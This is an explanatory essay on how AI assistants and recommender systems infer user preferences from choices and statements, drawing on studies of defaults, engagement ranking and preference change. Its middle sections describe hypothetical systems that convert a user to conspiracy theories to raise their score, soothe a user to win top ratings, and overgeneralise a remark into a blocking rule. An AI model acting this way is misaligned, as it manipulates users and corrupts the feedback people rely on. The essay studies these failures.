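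*Revealed-preference analysis with framing effects* shows how researchers can use fairly weak assumptions to work out the preferences of people who choose the same way under every frame. Imagine that an app ticks the sharing box for a random half of its users, and that 62% of them share, compared with 18% of the rest. Assume also that ticking the box never makes anyone less likely to share. Then the 18% who share despite an empty box would share either way, and the 38% who refuse despite a ticked box would refuse either way. About a third of these consistent users want to share. The other 44% go along with the default, so their choices don't show what they want. To estimate their preferences, a researcher would need to know how preferences are related to sensitivity to the default. If the users who mind sharing least are also the least likely to change a setting, more than a third of all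 users want to share.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming instead that people are resource rational, meaning that their apparent mistakes come from using limited time and mental effort sensibly. Under this assumption, a user is unlikely to always want the opposite of what she does, and the choices she made after thinking for longer count for more. The researchers say only that this may solve the problem. It would explain why a user in a hurry leaves a box ticked, but it explains the gift card result less easily, since swapping cards took hardly any effort.

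### The trouble with trusting choices

Platforms that rank posts and videos by what people click and watch also treat choices as evidence of what people want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host might refill the bowl, assuming the guest loves chips, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably be right.

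Their model divides the user into an impulsive self and a thoughtful one. Each item on the platform has a chance p of hooking the impulsive self, in which case the user moves straight on to the next item. Otherwise the thoughtful self decides whether to stay. After each item there is a chance q that the thoughtful self still wants more. While it does, an item is worth v to the user on average. Afterwards, items are worth nothing to her. Every item also costs her W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. This gives

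expected items viewed = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

expected value to the user = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

Here are some results with v = 2 and W = 1:

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More interesting | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More like potato chips | 0.8 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| Even more like potato chips | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

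In the second and fourth rows the user views ten items, so a platform that measures only the length of her visit can't distinguish the two cases, even though she benefits a lot from the visit in one and is no better off than if she had stayed away in the other. If p rises any further, she stops visiting altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when p is the only thing a platform can change, the setting that maximizes viewing leaves the user with a value of exactly zero. The platform in the model has no advertisers and is designed only to make its users happy, so the failure comes entirely from how it interprets their behavior.

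Content that is hard to put down is often good as well. When Kleinberg and colleagues let quality rise along with p, the user can benefit at first and lose out only later. In their model, the thoughtful self decides whether to open the app, which suggests that this decision is a better signal than the length of a visit. But even a user who returns every day has shown only that she expects to gain something, not how much.

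These are predictions from theory. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) provides a real demonstration, although it concerns Twitter's ranking algorithm as of February 2023. The researchers recruited 806 American users and collected, for each, the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. The algorithm chose tweets by predicting engagement, such as replies and time spent looking. The users then read all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

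Overall, users liked the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. The political tweets it chose were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this algorithm than without it. If we judge by time spent, the algorithm was giving people what they wanted, but their answers showed that they preferred the recent tweets on politics.

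Milli and colleagues planned these comparisons in advance, and the recent tweets came from accounts that users had chosen to follow, so users' taste in accounts doesn't explain the difference. The study shows that a system that learns from engagement can select things people say they would rather not see. It can't establish that the survey answers are closer to what people really want, since some users may enjoy an angry tweet and not like to admit it.

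### The trouble with trusting statements

Milli and colleagues also tried ranking by what users said. They kept the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the roughly twenty that person had judged. The resulting feeds were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost entirely because they contained fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feeds.

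Users got what they asked for, so this is a mistake only if it also matters that people hear from their opponents. The small pool of tweets may have exaggerated the effect, because Twitter's algorithm had picked about half of the pool and it may have contained few polite tweets from the other side. When the researchers broke ties in favor of tweets without hostility, the feeds became much less hostile without leaning further toward the reader's own side.

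Statements can also mislead an assistant when they describe an ideal. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food.

Alice may be having the moment of weakness she was worried about, in which case she will be grateful tomorrow if the assistant refuses. Or it may be her nephew's birthday and he wants a burger. She could type the same words in both cases. An assistant that always sides with the earlier instruction treats every exception as a lapse, and so holds Alice to a stricter diet than she wants. The model with two selves has the same bias, because Kleinberg and colleagues choose to treat the thoughtful self's preferences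 as the real ones. Since Alice is invented, her case shows how an assistant could make this error, but not how often assistants make it.

Alice asked for a rule, but most people just make remarks, which an assistant with a memory can turn into rules. Suppose an advertising network asks for the location of the earlier user with a w of 2.5. The benefit is 1 and the risk is 3, so, ignoring defaults, her score is 1 − 7.5 = −6.5 and she practically never agrees. A map app has a benefit of 4 and a risk of 1, which gives +1.5, so she shares her location with it 82% of the time. If she has just read about the advertising network, she may tell her assistant, "Don't share my location." She means it, and it fits her tradeoff for the network, but if the assistant saves it as a permanent rule, it will block the map app too.

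Annotators have documented the first half of this error. The most common fault they found in assistants' notes about users was overgeneralizing from a single request. The second half, in which the saved rule overrides what the user wants, is a prediction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good assistant should not carry preferences from one context to another without good reason. For location data, this could mean saving what the user was talking about along with what she said, and asking again when a request is different. Answering an unnecessary question takes a few seconds, but she can't retract data that the assistant has already shared.

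### When the assistant changes the user

In the cases so far, the user's tradeoff stayed the same while the assistant tried to learn it. Carroll and colleagues study what happens when the tradeoff can change, partly because of what the assistant does. In their model, how a person evaluates outcomes is part of the situation, so an AI system's actions can change it.

One of their examples is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If a system shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The original Bob gives each showing a score of −100, and the converted Bob gives it +100. Suppose that doing nothing scores 0 and the system tries to maximize the sum of Bob's scores, each given by Bob as he is at the time. Over three steps, showing him conspiracy theories scores

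−100 + 100 + 100 = +100

So the system converts him. It has done nothing except try to please Bob at every moment, but the original Bob would be appalled.

Using only the original Bob's scores prevents this, but it causes a different problem if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences. The system will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he loses interest, it will try to revive that interest. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. An assistant runs the same risk if it builds a profile of someone during a bad month and relies on it for years.

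Asking people at the end whether they are satisfied is even less safe. Alice's assistant might learn during training that soothing her worries about her health pleases her more than reminding her to eat well. She would end up eating badly, feeling fine about it and giving the assistant a top rating. Stopping the system from planning ahead is not enough either, since some kinds of influence, such as clickbait, work immediately.

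Carroll and colleagues compare eight such targets and find that all of them either encourage influence that people may not want or make the system too cautious to be useful. The strictest requires a system's behavior to be at least as good as doing nothing according to every possible version of the person. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this requirement.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think this is too strict, because any assistant will influence its users and some influence is good. A math tutor who didn't change how a student thinks would be a failure. They want to govern influence instead of eliminating it. Their model separates what an AI system does from how the interaction presents information and choices, which would include whether a box starts out ticked. They propose several limits on how a system may change someone, including that it shouldn't create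 too much conflict between her immediate wants and her longer-term commitments, and that she should endorse what happened when she looks back on it.

Alice's soothing assistant might pass that second test, because by then she no longer worries about her health. Kanwal and Tran also want separate limits on manipulation, which would have to cover cases like this. Their framework is a theoretical sketch that they haven't tested on people.

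The evidence that platforms have a lasting effect on people's views is mixed. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomized study in which people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 American elections became less politically polarized. Milli and colleagues cite a later study that changed how Facebook and Instagram ranked posts and found no significant effect on users' hostility toward the other side over periods of up to three months. Both could be right, because leaving a platform is a much bigger change than seeing its posts in a different order, but neither study was about AI assistants.

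The claim that an assistant would shift its user's privacy tradeoff is therefore still a prediction, but it has a plausible mechanism. Kanwal and Tran describe research showing that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when they had no strong preference beforehand. The user who shares because the box is ticked might get used to sharing, and her w might drift from 2.5 toward 1.5. The assistant's wrong estimate would then become correct, and testing its predictions would never reveal that it had been wrong.

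### Serving considered preferences

If a user's words and choices can both mislead, an assistant could try to serve what she would want after careful thought. The economist Richard Thaler and the law professor Cass Sunstein defend a similar aim for public policy. They think people make some choices they wouldn't make with full attention, complete information, unlimited mental ability and complete self-control, and that policy can steer them toward better ones. Their best-known example is a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever is displayed most prominently. The director can't give customers what they would choose on their own, because their choices depend on how she arranges the food.

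Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this approach assumes a perfectly rational person is trapped inside each real one. They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity. Most inconsistencies are harder to judge. The gap between the owners' price and the choosers' in the mug experiment seems irrational, but it doesn't show which price is the mistake.

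Infante and colleagues test the idea with a customer called Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner is Joe without his limitations. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not determine which is better for him overall. In that case he has no ranking of the two, though he still feels drawn to whatever is at the front. Infante and colleagues can find no principle of good reasoning that he would violate by taking it. So even perfect reasoning might not give Joe a preference that is independent of the display. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defends the approach they criticize, also accepts that sound reasoning may leave some options unranked.

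Psychologists distinguish a slow, reflective system of thought from a fast, automatic one. Infante and colleagues see no reason to expect the slow system to contain a complete set of preferences of its own, since it evolved later and seems to help when the fast one gets stuck. They therefore reject the suggestion that it is the rational inner person.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends considered preferences without supposing an ideal reasoner inside the person. It bases them on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. This may answer the psychological objection, but an assistant can't use it to choose a weight. A user whose w was always 1.5 would be perfectly consistent, and so would one whose w was always 3.5. The user in the example has a true w of 2.5 only because that value was assumed. For a real user, the box must start ticked or empty,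 or the app must make her choose, and each design might produce a different answer.

### Serving choices

An assistant could avoid this problem by following the user's choices without asking whether they are consistent. Sugden's alternative doesn't rely on correcting people's preferences. According to Collins, in *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*, Sugden wants economics to replace its utilitarian foundation with a contractarian one, which justifies arrangements by what people could agree to. In that spirit, an assistant might offer Alice the burger and the salad and let her decide.

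Following Alice's choices has the advantage that nobody has to diagnose her mistakes. But someone still has to decide which option appears first, and in the sharing example that decision moves the user from 18% to 62%. If the assistant ticks the box and then says it is respecting her choice, that choice is partly the assistant's. Following choices is easier to defend when they stay the same however the assistant presents the options, as when a user refuses to sell her location under either default.

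### Serving values and reasons

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want assistants to learn the values and reasons behind both words and choices. They divide a decision into three stages. A person evaluates the options by each of her values, weighs these evaluations against each other where she can, and then decides. Some options may remain unranked after the second stage, as cake and fruit do for SuperReasoner.

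Knowing users' reasons can help an assistant with new cases where a single weight would fail. Suppose two users both refuse to share their location with a social app. One dislikes advertising, and the other is afraid that a former partner will find her. An assistant that knows only that they refused will give them the same w and treat them alike. If it knows their reasons, it can predict that the first might share her location with a group of old friends, while the second would want to know exactly who is in the group.

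A user's reasons don't show how much of one thing she would give up for another, though. An assistant that knows she dislikes advertising would still need some evidence from her choices to tell whether a $3 discount would make up for it. It would also have to identify her reasons correctly, and assistants already make many mistakes about simpler facts, such as whether a user is learning French.

For difficult cases, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe an ideal assistant that admits when it doesn't know what the user wants, doesn't claim that one option is better when the choice is hard, helps the user understand the options, and lets the user decide. They also think the user's deeper values can sometimes take priority over what the user is asking for at the moment, which brings back the problem of Alice and the fast food. They leave it to society to settle what a good assistant should do. In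 the meantime, the assistant could ask Alice why she has changed her mind. Her answer would probably be sincere, but it might not give the real reason. The shoppers who kept whichever gift card they had started with also gave sincere explanations.
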